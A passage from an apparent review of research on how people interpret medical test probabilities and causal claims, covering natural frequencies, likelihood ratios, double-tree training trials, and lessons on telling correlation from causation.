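Other results fit the evolutionary view less well. If a specialised mechanism handled counts automatically, success should depend little on a person's ability, but Chapman and Liu found that it depended heavily on numeracy. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (2015) reports that people reasoned better when they could move cards around, both with single-event probabilities and with counts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mind can't handle single-event probabilities at all.

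Simpler arithmetic must explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested a short version of their problems, which gave the share of women who test positive (10.3%) and the share who both have cancer and test positive (0.8%). Students only had to divide one number by the other, and the researchers accepted answers that left the division undone. Students were still right only 28% of the time, compared with 50% when they were given the equivalent counts.

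The dispute makes little difference to someone writing a leaflet. Johnson and Tubau note that both camps regard natural frequencies as the most reliable aid, and both agree that counts without the right structure are hardly better than percentages. The dispute matters more to a teacher. If the mind is adapted to counts, pupils should learn to convert everything into counts, but if people mainly need to see how the sets relate, any clear diagram might do. Courses that use trees and grids usually teach counts and diagrams together, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

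### Do counts help the public?

Most of this research used students or doctors. The main evidence that presenting numbers as counts also helps the wider public came from a 2009 study by Mirta Galesic, Gigerenzer and Nora Straubinger. Its participants included older people and people with poor numeracy, and about half of all participants gave acceptable answers. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016) argue in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* that this success came from how the answers were scored.

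One of the problems concerned a scan of the fold of skin at an unborn child's neck, which can indicate Down's syndrome. Of 10,000 pregnant women, 15 were carrying a child with the condition, and 12 of them tested positive, as did 799 of the others. The correct answer is 12 out of the 811 who tested positive, or 1.5%. The 2009 study counted any answer below 5% as correct, on the grounds that such an estimate was good enough for a health decision. But a person who only repeated the base rate, 15 out of 10,000, would also have met this standard.

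Pighin and colleagues gave this problem and a similar one about diabetes to 160 Americans online. Under the lenient rule, about 60% were right with counts and about 16% with percentages, much as in the original study. When only the exact answer counted, 2% were right with counts and none with percentages. Even when the researchers accepted anything within a tenth of the correct value, no more than 7% of any group were right. With counts, 28% of people gave the base rate as their answer.

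The difference between 0.15% and 1.5% arguably matters little, since a woman's child probably doesn't have the condition in either case. A second experiment, with 104 people, therefore described a more accurate test, for which 15 of 25 positive results were correct. The right answer was 60%, so repeating the base rate was a serious mistake. Only 20% of the people who saw counts put the chance above one half, compared with 71% of those who saw percentages.

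This doesn't show that percentages improved understanding. Only 6% of people who saw percentages found the exact answer, compared with 16% of those who saw counts, and that difference could be due to chance. The most common mistake with percentages was to subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity, which gives about 99.9%. People who did this landed on the correct side of 50% by luck, and a woman who believed the figure would think her child almost certain to have the condition.

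In *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests*, McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018) object that the critique rests on a single task and a crude scoring rule, and they point to more than 20 years of research in favour of counts. The first objection is fair for the second experiment, since one problem with unusual numbers can't show how often counts mislead people. The scoring rule is also crude, because its cut-off at one half treats 99.9% as a success. But neither objection restores the original claim about the public, which depended on counting the base rate as a correct answer.

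### When the words get in the way

The problems in this dispute were also badly written. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 British adults to test how much the wording mattered. The usual version of the neck-fold problem first says that a woman carrying a child with Down's syndrome may not test positive, and then that "12 of every 15 such women" will. The clearer version leaves out the first statement and names the group beside each number. It introduces the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", and its question follows the order in which people have to write the answer.

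The table shows how many people gave the exact answer. A dash means that the experiment did not test percentages for a single patient.

| Experiment and subject | Percentages | Counts, usual wording | Counts, clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diabetes | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 2. Diabetes | – | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| 3. Diabetes | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| 4. Down's syndrome | – | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| 5. Down's syndrome | – | 1.9% | 21.1% |
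| 6. Down's syndrome, easier numbers | – | 4.0% | 22.7% |
| 7. Unnamed genetic illness | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

Counts had a clear advantage over percentages only with the clearer wording, which produced an average gain of 14.6 percentage points over the usual wording. In the third experiment, the clearer version also explained why false positives happen, but this seems to have added nothing. Problems with normalised frequencies remained hard even when clearly worded. In the sixth experiment, only 4.3% of people solved a clearly worded version that gave each group's results as percentages.

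The phrase "In addition to those 12 women" is a strong hint about what to add. In the sixth experiment, Sirota and colleagues left out the number of true positives at that point, and clearer wording still raised success by almost 19 points, so the hint can't fully explain the improvement.

In the fifth experiment, only 10% of participants solved the word problem, but 86.7% of the same people gave the right answer when they were then shown the sum, "12 out of (12 + 799)". Most of them could do the addition but couldn't work out from the text that they needed it.

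The participants earned between 30 pence and £1 for questionnaires that took a few minutes, and some probably didn't try very hard. That may partly explain why they did so much worse than the students in Salzburg. However, people may not read a screening leaflet very carefully either. Sirota and colleagues conclude that it is simplest to tell patients the positive predictive value and explain where it comes from, rather than asking them to calculate it.

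### Two positive tests in a row

Doctors often follow a positive result with another test, and natural frequencies are then much less convenient because people have to multiply by percentages again. If a second mammogram is also positive, they have to calculate 80% of the 8 women with cancer and 9.6% of the 95 without it. That leaves about 6 true positives and 9 false ones, so the chance of cancer is 6 out of 15, or 40%.

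A likelihood ratio avoids them. It is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% ÷ 9.6%, or about 8, and it shows how many times more likely a positive result is in someone who has the disease. The calculation starts from the odds of disease, which are the number of people with it against the number without it:

before testing: 10 to 990

after one positive result: 10 × 8 = 80 to 990

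after two positive results: 80 × 8 = 640 to 990

The last figure means 640 out of 1,630, or 39%, which matches the 40% apart from rounding. Both methods assume that the second test errs independently of the first. In practice the same harmless lump might cause a false positive on both tests, and a second positive result would then be weaker evidence.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two formats in a crossover trial. In random order, 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz tried both formats on a problem about an unnamed virus.

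| | Natural frequencies | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Most students who solved the one-test problem using counts failed the two-test problem. Of those 119 students, 12 solved it, compared with 29 of 71 when they used likelihood ratios. But even with likelihood ratios, almost nine in ten of all students failed the two-test problem, and students found this format harder to understand. Many subtracted the 80 from 1,000 and answered "80 to 920". The scoring also slightly favored likelihood ratios, because "640 to 990" counted as correct even though a patient would still want to know that it means 39%.

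Hoffrage and colleagues had earlier found that presenting the numbers as counts raised medical students' success by an average of 37 points on four harder kinds of problem, including some with two or three tests. The results probably differ because only some studies made students work out the counts themselves. Schulz and colleagues note that previous studies of two tests supplied the counts for the second test, so students only had to pick out the right ones.

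Among the 90 students who had seen similar problems before, likelihood ratios had no advantage for two tests. Schulz and colleagues suspect that practice with natural frequencies makes people less flexible when another method would be better. But the study did not assign students to have that experience, so those who had it may have differed in other ways. A trial could test the idea by teaching one group natural frequencies alone and another group both methods.

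### Redesign, steer or teach

People disagree about what to do when the public misreads numbers, and one proposal is to redesign the information. According to Hoffrage and colleagues, several medical bodies, including Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, already recommend natural frequencies. The experiments suggest that these bodies should also recommend stating the answer, since most readers will not work it out from the counts alone. A leaflet could say, for example, "of 103 women with a positive result, 8 have cancer."

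Those who favour changing how numbers are presented still have to show that people remember the redesigned figures and use them when making decisions. Trials of fact boxes, which are short tables of benefits and harms, have tried to show this. Supporters also have to explain why a company or screening programme that gains from a misleading figure would replace it.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose steering people's choices with nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people tend to choose one of them, without a ban or a payment. Gigerenzer gives the example of a screening invitation with an appointment already booked, which a woman has to cancel if she doesn't want it. Thaler and Sunstein argue that people make predictable errors in reasoning, including when applying Bayes' rule, and that every choice has to be presented in some way,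 so whoever designs it may as well make it helpful. A nudge can also reach people who would never attend a lesson or read a table.

Gigerenzer objects that booked appointments raise attendance without improving understanding, and that officials may have interests of their own. He also says such persuasion is why women in the European Union know less than Russian women about the benefit of screening. But the countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that persuasion is the cause.

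Supporters of nudges need to show that nudges steer people towards what they would choose if they understood the figures. A breast screening trial could give one group of women a full explanation and count how many attend. If many stayed away, it would be hard to argue that nudging women with a booked appointment serves them. Supporters also need evidence that the effects of nudges last, and a House of Lords inquiry found little.

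Gigerenzer would rather teach people a lasting skill. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff call this boosting, and contrast it with nudging because people keep the skill and decide where to use it. Gigerenzer rejects the comparison of reasoning errors with optical illusions, which persist even after they are explained. He cites a study in Beijing in which most sixth-graders, a third of fifth-graders and a sixth of fourth-graders solved problems given in natural frequencies. None could solve them when they were given as probabilities. The study is good evidence that children can use counts, but adults mostly see percentages and would have to convert them to counts themselves.

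Teaching must also achieve something that changing how numbers are presented can't achieve more cheaply. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students one problem in percentages and another in counts, before and after an hour's training. Before the training, 36% solved the percentage problem and 68% solved the count problem. Afterwards, 64% and 89% did, so the training helped even with counts. However, the problems differed in more than their format, which may explain part of the gap between them. Some of the gain may also come from practice, because the students answered the same two questions twice within a short time and there was no untrained group for comparison. To justify the cost of lessons, supporters of skill-building need trials that include an untrained group and measure whether people retain the skills, apply them to new problems and make better decisions.

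## Trials that teach people to work out what a test result means

Early experiments tried to teach people to interpret test results by setting them problems and giving the correct answer after each one, but this had little success. A learner who answers 75% and is told that the correct answer is 32% knows that their answer was wrong but not why, and the next problem will have different numbers. Later courses therefore teach a procedure that works for any problem of this kind.

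### Formulas, trees and double trees

*How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, by Steib, Büchter and colleagues, uses the example of a pregnant woman whose prenatal screening test for Down's syndrome is positive and who wants to know how likely it is that her child has the condition. The base rate is 3%, the test's sensitivity is 75% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

A learner who uses the formula puts the three percentages into Bayes' rule:

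0.03 × 0.75 ÷ (0.03 × 0.75 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.071 ≈ 32%

This means remembering the formula and where each number goes, including the 97%, which the problem doesn't state. Schools often teach the same calculation with a probability tree. The first fork divides the pregnancies into 3% and 97%, and the second divides each branch by test result. The learner multiplies along the branches to get 2.25% for true positives and 4.85% for false positives, then divides 2.25% by the sum of the two.

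With a frequency tree, the learner imagines 10,000 pregnancies and works out the counts at each fork. The child has Down's syndrome in 300 of them (3%) and doesn't in the other 9,700. Of the 300 women in the first group, 225 (75%) test positive, as do 485 (5%) of the 9,700 in the second. That makes 710 positive tests, and in 225 of them, again about 32%, the child has Down's syndrome.

Learners work out the counts themselves, instead of being given them like the readers in the experiments on presentation, so the method is still useful when nobody has written a clear leaflet.

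A double tree adds two more rows to the bottom of a frequency tree.

| Row | Counts |
|---|---|
| All pregnancies | 10,000 |
| By condition | 300 with Down's syndrome; 9,700 without |
| By condition and test result | 225 positive and 75 negative; 485 positive and 9,215 negative |
| By test result | 710 positive; 9,290 negative |
| All pregnancies | 10,000 |

An ordinary frequency tree stops at the third row, and the learner has to remember to add the 225 and the 485. A double tree adds lines from both numbers to their total, 710, below them. The line down from 300 to 225 gives the sensitivity (225/300), and the line up from 710 to 225 gives the positive predictive value (225/710), so the drawing shows the two conditional probabilities as different routes to the same number.

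The common wrong answers to this problem come from recognisable mistakes. Someone who mistakes the test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is correct says 75%, and someone who subtracts the false-positive rate from the sensitivity says 70%. Others give the base rate (3%), the share of all women who test positive (7.1%), or the share of all women who test positive and are carrying a child with the condition (2.25%).

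### The first follow-up tests

In 2001 the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, which compared versions of a computer tutorial. Some taught people to put percentages into Bayes' rule, and others taught them to turn the percentages into counts, called natural frequencies. Both helped people with new problems, but those who had learned the rule forgot more. Steckelberg and colleagues cite a comparison from this work in which, three months after the lesson, people taught with a tree of counts reached 100% correct solutions, against 57% for those taught with a tree of percentages. Gigerenzer later wrote that people who had learned with natural frequencies showed no sign of the usual forgetting.

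That is a strong claim to rest on small samples made up mostly of medical students. In Study 1a, the article's first experiment, so few people came back for the last test that one or two of them could have changed a group's result considerably. A one-hour classroom tutorial by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, also for medical students, had a more modest result, with 47% of answers correct two months later.

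*Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, by Ruscio, provides better evidence that people forget the formula faster. He assigned 113 students to learn Bayes' rule, 2 × 2 tables, frequency trees or frequency grids, which show each member of the imagined group as a square or symbol. All the students read instructions, watched a demonstration and could ask questions. The four groups did equally well on new problems immediately afterwards. Four weeks later, the students who had learned Bayes' rule solved fewer problems than any of the other groups and understood the reasoning less well.

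Teaching with counts doesn't guarantee that people remember what they learned, however. Steckelberg and colleagues recruited 184 people in Hamburg who had never studied statistics, including biology and sports students, trainee nurses, and working nurses on a course. Each used a written tutorial on either the frequency tree or the 2 × 2 table to work through five problems. Four weeks later, they tried five new problems without the tutorial.

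The two methods worked equally well, but participants forgot most of what they learned from either. With the tutorial in front of them, 58% solved at least four of the five problems. A month later, about 26% of those who returned solved that many, and around 70% solved one or none. Since very few fell in between, most people seem to have either remembered the method or forgotten it entirely. The problems already gave the numbers as counts, which should have made them easier.

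People forgot the last step. At the second session they still put the numbers in the right places in the tree or table about two thirds of the time, but then made the correct calculation in only about 22% of cases. The most common mistake was to divide the number of ill people by the number of positive results. Another was to divide the true positives by the number of ill people, which is the transposed conditional again.

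Correct answers among the 160 gynaecologists rose from 21% to 87% after training, which Gigerenzer describes as a single session of continuing medical education. He mentions no untrained group, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 66 points. He also mentions no later test, so the 87% applies only to doctors who had just learned the method, and the Hamburg results show how much can disappear within a month.

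### Five groups of students in Germany

The 2025 trial by Steib and colleagues had a large sample and an untrained group that took the same tests, both of which most earlier studies lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 255 law students and 260 medical students to five groups. Four groups took a computer course that lasted 32 minutes on average, including about 10 minutes for an exercise with feedback. The fifth group took no course.

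One course taught the double tree. Another taught the unit square, a square that the learner draws and divides so that the area of each part matches its share of the group. A third taught learners to convert percentages into counts without drawing a diagram. The fourth taught the probability tree with percentages, and experienced teachers helped the researchers make it a good lesson.

Every test problem gave percentages and no picture, and students had to type in a number. An answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the true value, and none of the well-known mistakes led to an answer that close. The scoring was much stricter than in some of the experiments on presentation, and a student was very unlikely to pass by guessing.

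The table shows the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school grades in mathematics. The estimates come from a statistical model with the same assumed starting point for all five groups.

| Course | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree with percentages | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a drawing | 15% | 56% | 34% |
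| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

Students who learned the double tree gained 57 points immediately and were still 42 points above their starting score eight weeks later. Untrained students gained 11 points and kept 10, presumably because they had practised and some problems were repeated. The half-hour course itself therefore added about 46 points at first. After eight weeks it still added about 32, which is about 70% of the immediate benefit and about one extra correct answer for every three problems.

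The other three courses did almost as well on the day, with an advantage of about 30 points over no course. Eight weeks later, that advantage was only 8 to 13 points. Students who took the course in counts alone had gained 19 points by then, but the untrained group had gained about half as much, so comparing scores only before and after the course would have overstated its effect.

The students' rough notes help to explain the difference. Right after the lesson, 79% of students who had learned the double tree drew one, and eight weeks later 50% still drew one with counts. For the unit square, the share fell from 58% to 22%. The unit square is unfamiliar, and a base rate of 0.5% leaves a strip too thin to draw to scale. In an earlier pencil-and-paper version of the unit-square course, which used problems with higher base rates, students went from about 10% correct to between 80% and 90%, so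 the method may suit some problems better than others.

Eight weeks after the lesson, 78% of the students who had learned the probability tree still drew it, far more than in any other group, but most of their answers were wrong. Like the people in Hamburg, they could set out the numbers but often couldn't finish the calculation. The double tree may last better because it shows the total number of positive results separately, but a 2 × 2 table with totals does too, and it did no better than the ordinary tree in Hamburg.

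The trial also bears on the dispute about why natural frequencies help. Courses that used only counts or only a drawing worked about equally well, and the course that used the double tree, which combines the two, worked better than either. This suggests that learners benefit from seeing how the groups relate as well as from simpler arithmetic. But the unit square also combines the two, and it worked no better than counts alone. In the test straight after the lesson, the courses with drawings also reduced the transposed conditional more than the counts-only course, after which the error fell about as much as it did among people who took no course.

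The trial can't show that a double tree is better than an ordinary frequency tree, because none of the five groups learned the ordinary one. Most other courses use the ordinary tree, which is quicker to draw. A teacher who already uses frequency trees has good reason to try adding the extra rows, but there is no direct evidence yet that they help.

### Trees against formulas in South Korea

In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed medical students at two South Korean universities one of two 15-minute videos, one explaining the frequency tree and the other the formula. The students answered two questions before the video, five immediately after it and five more a month later, along with two non-medical questions. The analysis covered 231 students, of whom 176 completed the last test.

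| | Before | Straight after | A month later | Non-medical problems, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency tree | 68.7% | 87.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Formula | 69.4% | 86.0% | 68.1% | 71.4% |

Chance could easily have produced all the differences between the two video groups. The trial was big enough to detect a medium-sized difference but would probably have missed a small one. The formula video used a 2 × 2 table of counts to explain where each part of the formula comes from, so both groups saw natural frequencies. The trial is therefore weak evidence about teaching the formula by itself. Ruscio's students learned one method or the other, which may be why he found a clearer difference.

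The most surprising result is the 69% before any training, compared with 15% in Germany. Part of the gap comes from the questions, which were multiple choice with four options. A student who can't do the calculation has a one in four chance of guessing right, and a student whose wrong answer isn't among the options knows to try again. But the researchers found no sign of pure guessing in the students' written working. They suggest that the students were unusually able, since entry to medical school in South Korea is extremely competitive, and that payment and an exam-like setting made them try hard.

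The high scores don't seem to come from an earlier class on test accuracy, which about 60% of the students had taken. Before the video, those students averaged 69%, the same as students who hadn't taken it. The two groups were at different stages of their degrees, so this isn't a fair test of the class, but any lasting benefit from it was too small to show.

A month after the video, scores had fallen almost back to where they started. The trial can't establish whether the students had forgotten nearly everything, because the testing conditions had also changed. Most of the later questions were new and may have been harder. The students also answered them at home, perhaps with less effort, whereas they had taken the first two tests under supervision in a computer room. An untrained group would have shown how much these changes alone lowered scores. In Steib's trial, the untrained students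 scored almost the same on both later tests, so it is reasonable to attribute the other groups' decline to forgetting. Kim and colleagues had no untrained group, so the benefit of their videos after a month could be anything from nothing to a good part of the original 17 or 18 points.

Kim and colleagues put more weight on a result among the 94 students who had never taken a class on test accuracy. A month after watching the videos, the tree group got 75% right and the formula group got 59%. On the non-medical problems, the scores were 83% and 66%. Among students who had taken a class, the formula group did slightly better on both sets of problems. The researchers conclude that medical schools should teach the tree early, before students get used to the formula.

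The explanation is plausible, because 50% of the tree group without earlier training used the tree in their written working, compared with 28% of those with it. But the published averages imply that only about 35 students without earlier training took the last test in the tree group and about 31 in the formula group. The researchers also tested each subgroup separately and did not report a test of whether the subgroups differed. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that this difference is on the borderline of statistical significance. Teaching the tree first is a sensible default, because it requires nothing extra and might help, but another trial would have to confirm the advantage.

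### Using the method on new problems

A learner could pass these tests by memorising how to solve the mammogram problem, so researchers also ask about unfamiliar subjects. In Steib's trial, medical students had to judge what a lie detector's result implied about whether a suspect knew of a crime, and law students had to interpret a Covid antibody test. Students did about as well on these problems as on those from their own field. They also did about as well when asked how likely a person with a negative result is to be healthy, which neither the worked example nor the exercise had covered. Someone who had only memorised "true positives divided by all positives" would have got that question wrong.

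In one non-medical problem, the South Korean students had to judge how likely it was that a tax return flagged as wrong really contained an error. They scored slightly higher on the non-medical problems than on the medical ones. But there were only two non-medical problems, and the students weren't tested on similar ones before the video, so some could probably have solved them without it.

The mushroom and choir problems that Feufel and colleagues set German medical students give some idea of how general the improvement is. On the mushroom problem, which gave percentages, 173 of the 577 students went from a wrong answer to a right one after the hour's class, and only 8 went from right to wrong. But even after the class, students did no better on this problem than they had done beforehand on the choir problem, which gave counts. Many students apparently still find it hard to turn percentages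 into counts, even when they have just practised it.

These results all show transfer between problems with the same structure. The subject changes from a disease to a tax return, but students are still given a base rate and the two error rates, and they know that a calculation is expected. A letter calling a woman back after a mammogram may contain none of these numbers, and if she guesses the base rate wrong, her answer will be off even if she draws the double tree correctly.

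Training might still help if it taught people to look up the base rate. Researchers could easily test for this by leaving the base rate out of a problem and counting how many people notice, but they didn't do so in these trials. Participants were also asked for a probability rather than a decision, so the results can't show whether a doctor who has learned the method would explain a test result differently or whether a patient would choose differently.

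Most of the courses also covered only the simplest case, in which a person is either ill or well and takes one test with two possible results. A learner can extend a tree to a second test by adding another row of branches, but most of the students Schulz and colleagues tested failed at that step. Steib and colleagues note that their results may not apply to repeated tests or tests that can give an unclear result.

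### Who learns, and how far students resemble the public

People who are good at mathematics start ahead and usually learn more. In Steib's trial, law students did worse than medical students at every stage, and their school mathematics grades were also lower, averaging 9.7 out of 15 compared with 12.7. The double tree at first seemed to be an exception, because straight after the lesson students had gained about the same amount from it whatever their grades. Steib and colleagues describe it as the only course equally suited to all levels.

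Their own estimates for the later test make that less certain. Among students who learned the double tree, the model predicts that one with grades one standard deviation above the average would solve 77% of problems straight after the lesson and 71% eight weeks later. One with grades one standard deviation below the average would solve 67% and then 43%, having learned nearly as much but forgotten much more. These estimates have a margin of error of several points. Even the weaker student would be about 24 points ahead of a similar student who had taken no course, but people who find mathematics hard may still need a reminder after a few weeks. A trial could test a short refresher, which would be cheap, by comparing students who received one with students who didn't.

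Steib and colleagues argue that their results should also apply to school pupils, because the meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that experts and other people did about equally well on these problems and benefited about equally from natural frequencies. But the meta-analysis covers people who read the problems without any training, so it doesn't show that different groups learn equally fast or remember equally well. In the trial by Steib and colleagues, the law and medical students differed considerably in their results.

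The Hamburg participants were closer to the general public. They were aged 19 to 54, and many had mediocre grades in mathematics. But about 70% had spent more than 12 years at school, and Steckelberg and colleagues expected people without the qualifications for university to do worse. The poor results after four weeks are still a more realistic guide than any medical school results to what a leaflet-style tutorial would achieve among patients. They are less informative about the double tree, which might have done better with the same people. The trial also had no untrained group and didn't test people before the tutorial, so its 26% could represent a modest lasting benefit or hardly any.

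Trial participants and patients may also differ in their willingness to learn. Steckelberg and colleagues approached 238 people to find 184 participants, and all of those approached were already taking some kind of course. The German law and medical students each received about $75 for some three and a half hours of work, but only if they came back for the last test. The South Korean students were also paid. Patients who have just received a worrying result have a stronger reason to want the answer, but they may be too worried to learn a method for finding it. To use a double tree then, they would need to have learned it earlier, perhaps years earlier at school, but none of these trials tested people more than about three months after teaching them.

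## Studies that teach people to tell correlation from causation

No formula or diagram can show whether a correlation is causal, so readers have to think of other explanations themselves. When a headline links breakfast to school grades, for example, they have to consider that children who eat breakfast may also sleep better or have richer parents. Courses in statistics and research methods teach this reasoning among many other things, and researchers have also designed lessons of ten to ninety minutes that focus on it.

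### Whole courses

Many false beliefs about causes start from a handful of cases, such as two colds that cleared up soon after a remedy. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports four experiments on teaching people the law of large numbers, the rule that a large random sample is a better guide than a small one. In the first, some people read a four-page explanation that illustrated the rule with red and blue gumballs in an urn, while others saw it applied to three everyday examples.

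Everyone then answered questions in their own words. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day, winning on the right-hand machine and losing on the left-hand one. An old man who has played both for years tells him that the right-hand machine is the worse bet, but Keith dismisses this because of his own results. People who answered well pointed out that the old man had seen far more plays than Keith.

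Both kinds of training made people more likely to reason with the law of large numbers. The training examples all concerned things that can be measured objectively, but people who learned from them improved just as much on questions about personal impressions, such as which college to choose. However, trained participants were told in the test booklet that the law might help with many of the problems, a reminder people don't get when they read an advertisement for a remedy.

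The fourth experiment tested people without the reminder. The researchers telephoned students on a statistics course, at the beginning or the end of term, for what seemed to be an opinion survey about sport. Those called at the end gave more statistical explanations, for example of why an outstanding newcomer often has a less impressive second season. Such a player has usually been lucky as well as good, and the luck rarely lasts. The same pattern can make remedies seem to work, because people tend to take them when they feel worst and would often have improved anyway. But luck is a familiar idea in sport, and the same students might not have thought of it when a supplement seemed to work.

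Longer training may do more. In 1988 Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry, partly by testing the same students again after two years. Training in psychology and medicine improved students' reasoning about chance and confounding, while training in chemistry did not. One likely reason is that psychologists and doctors deal with people who differ in many ways at once, while chemists can usually hold everything else constant. The students had chosen their subjects, though, so those who chose psychology may have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. Most people will also never get two years of graduate training.

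Mueller and Coon (2013) added explicit instruction on interpreting correlations to an introductory psychology course. Students misinterpreted 28% of correlational findings at the start of the term and 7% at the end. The study had no control group, so the rest of the course and practice with the test may explain part of the improvement. The error rates cover only correlational findings, so a student who had learned to reject every causal claim would also have scored well.

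### A worksheet about algebra

Psychologists at a large university in the American Midwest tested a ten-minute worksheet for students. It describes a report that found 84% of top earners had taken Algebra 2, an advanced high school mathematics course. Legislators in 20 states responded by requiring the course for graduation. Anthony Carnevale, the report's lead author, warned them that the causal link was "very, very weak".

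Readers may also transpose the conditional in the 84% figure. It is the probability that a top earner took Algebra 2, P(Algebra 2|top earner), but a pupil choosing courses wants to know the probability that someone who takes Algebra 2 becomes a top earner, P(top earner|Algebra 2). Invented counts for 1,000 workers show how different the two can be.

| | Took Algebra 2 | Did not take it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
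| Top earners | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Other workers | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| All | 534 | 466 | 1,000 |

In this example, 84 of the 534 workers who took the course are top earners (about 16%), compared with 16 of the 466 who didn't take it (about 3%). Taking the course is associated with higher pay, but about five in six of the people who took it are not top earners.

By itself, the 84% doesn't even show a correlation. If 84% of the other workers had also taken the course, 10% of those who took it and 10% of those who didn't would be top earners. The worksheet also gives percentages for low earners, so readers can see that there is a correlation, but they still have to work out what explains it.

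Students using the worksheet first judge whether the evidence is convincing and whether the legislators made a good decision. They then consider what would have happened without the course, how algebra could raise someone's pay, whether the two groups were otherwise alike, and whether certain kinds of pupils had chosen the course. They also consider third factors that could lead to both taking algebra and earning high pay, such as better schools or a plan to go to college anyway. Finally, they look at diagrams in which arrows show possible causes.

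The students were in their third or fourth year and had already passed a statistics course, but 66% found the evidence convincing and 63% approved of the legislators' decision. By the last question, more than 75% accepted a diagram in which a third factor explained both algebra and pay. The questions had led them towards this answer, so their agreement shows they could follow the argument, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

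Tasks about other claims were a better test. In one, students read about a survey of 450 students in which those who listened to music while studying got higher exam marks. The researchers in the story concluded that students should listen to music. In another, students drew diagrams of the possible explanations for a headline such as "Smiling increases longevity". They did tasks like these in the week before the worksheet, straight after it and a week later.

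| | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms of the study (0–4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Kinds of causal explanation drawn (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Students who rated the study as supporting the causal claim | 48% | about the same | 37% |

The clearest gain was in the students' diagrams. Before the worksheet, 34% of students drew only one kind of explanation, and afterwards nobody did. The gain is smaller than it may sound because a simple arrow from one thing to the other also counted as a kind, so an average of 2.40 kinds could mean the headline's own claim and one or two alternatives.

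More than a third of the students still thought that a correlational study supported a causal claim, even after a lesson on this mistake. Some may have meant only that the results were consistent with the claim. One student rated the support at 4 out of 5 but wrote that a correlational study "can't determine cause". Written reasons are probably a better measure of understanding than ratings, but a person who states the objection and still gives the study a high rating may also act on the study's advice.

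Only 97 of the 240 students on the course completed all three sessions, and there was no untaught comparison group. The students were also taking a research methods course, though it had not yet covered correlations and experiments. Because none of the tasks described an experiment, the researchers couldn't tell whether students had become better at judging evidence or just more critical of every study.

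### Distinguishing a survey from an experiment

To separate better judgement from general distrust, a test has to include studies that do justify a causal conclusion. A simple measure is then:

P(causal conclusion|experiment) − P(causal conclusion|survey)

A person who always draws causal conclusions, or never does, scores zero. The people whom Bleske-Rechek and colleagues questioned in restaurants scored about zero as a group because they drew causal conclusions from surveys as often as from experiments.

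Willett (2023), in *Why Correlation Doesn't Imply Causation*, asked American students about both correlational studies and experiments. A lesson taught them to draw causal diagrams of the possible explanations for a result. For example, if a survey finds that people who meditate recover faster from colds, arrows might run from good health to both meditation and recovery. In an experiment that assigns people to meditate at random, the arrow from health to meditation disappears, because chance alone decides who meditates.

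In the first of three experiments on teaching students to tell correlation from causation, beginners in psychology learned more when they had to explain the practice problems to themselves, while students on a research methods course learned more from worked examples or from comparing similar cases. But many students had trouble recognising whether a description referred to a survey or an experiment, which they needed to do before a diagram could help them.

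In the second experiment, Willett therefore added instructions on identifying the type of study, but they didn't improve students' ability to do this or their causal judgements. In the third version, which worked best, Willett warned students that people often misjudge evidence from observational studies and repeatedly told them to consider how the researchers had done the study.

The third experiment also tested the effect of prior beliefs. Students were more willing to accept a causal conclusion when the result matched what they expected. This was still true after the lesson, although they then gave more weight to the type of study. This is a serious limitation for claims about food and medicine, because people often already have strong opinions about them. A lesson may help someone doubt a surprising claim about coffee without changing their belief that their own vitamins work.

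### A ring that does nothing

Researchers in Spain have taught teenagers with a lesson that begins by deceiving them. In the first version, described in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013), the researchers told pupils at a technology summer camp that a small bar of ferrite would improve their physical and mental abilities. The later version for schools, which Martínez and colleagues tested, uses a metal ring that supposedly comes from a top research laboratory.

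Pupils wear the ring while they solve a maze and play a memory game, so they can't tell how well they would have done without it. Two volunteers then try two balance and flexibility exercises, doing each first without the ring and then with it. By the second attempt they have warmed up and practised, and the instructor praises them even if they do no better. After this demonstration, 90% of 837 pupils thought the ring worked at least a little, and 18% thought it worked very well. On average they guessed it cost between 25 and 50 euros.

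The instructor then reveals that the ring does nothing and explains the mistakes in the demonstration, where the games had no comparison and the exercises had an unfair one. The deception is meant to overcome people's common tendency to believe that others are biased but not that they themselves are.

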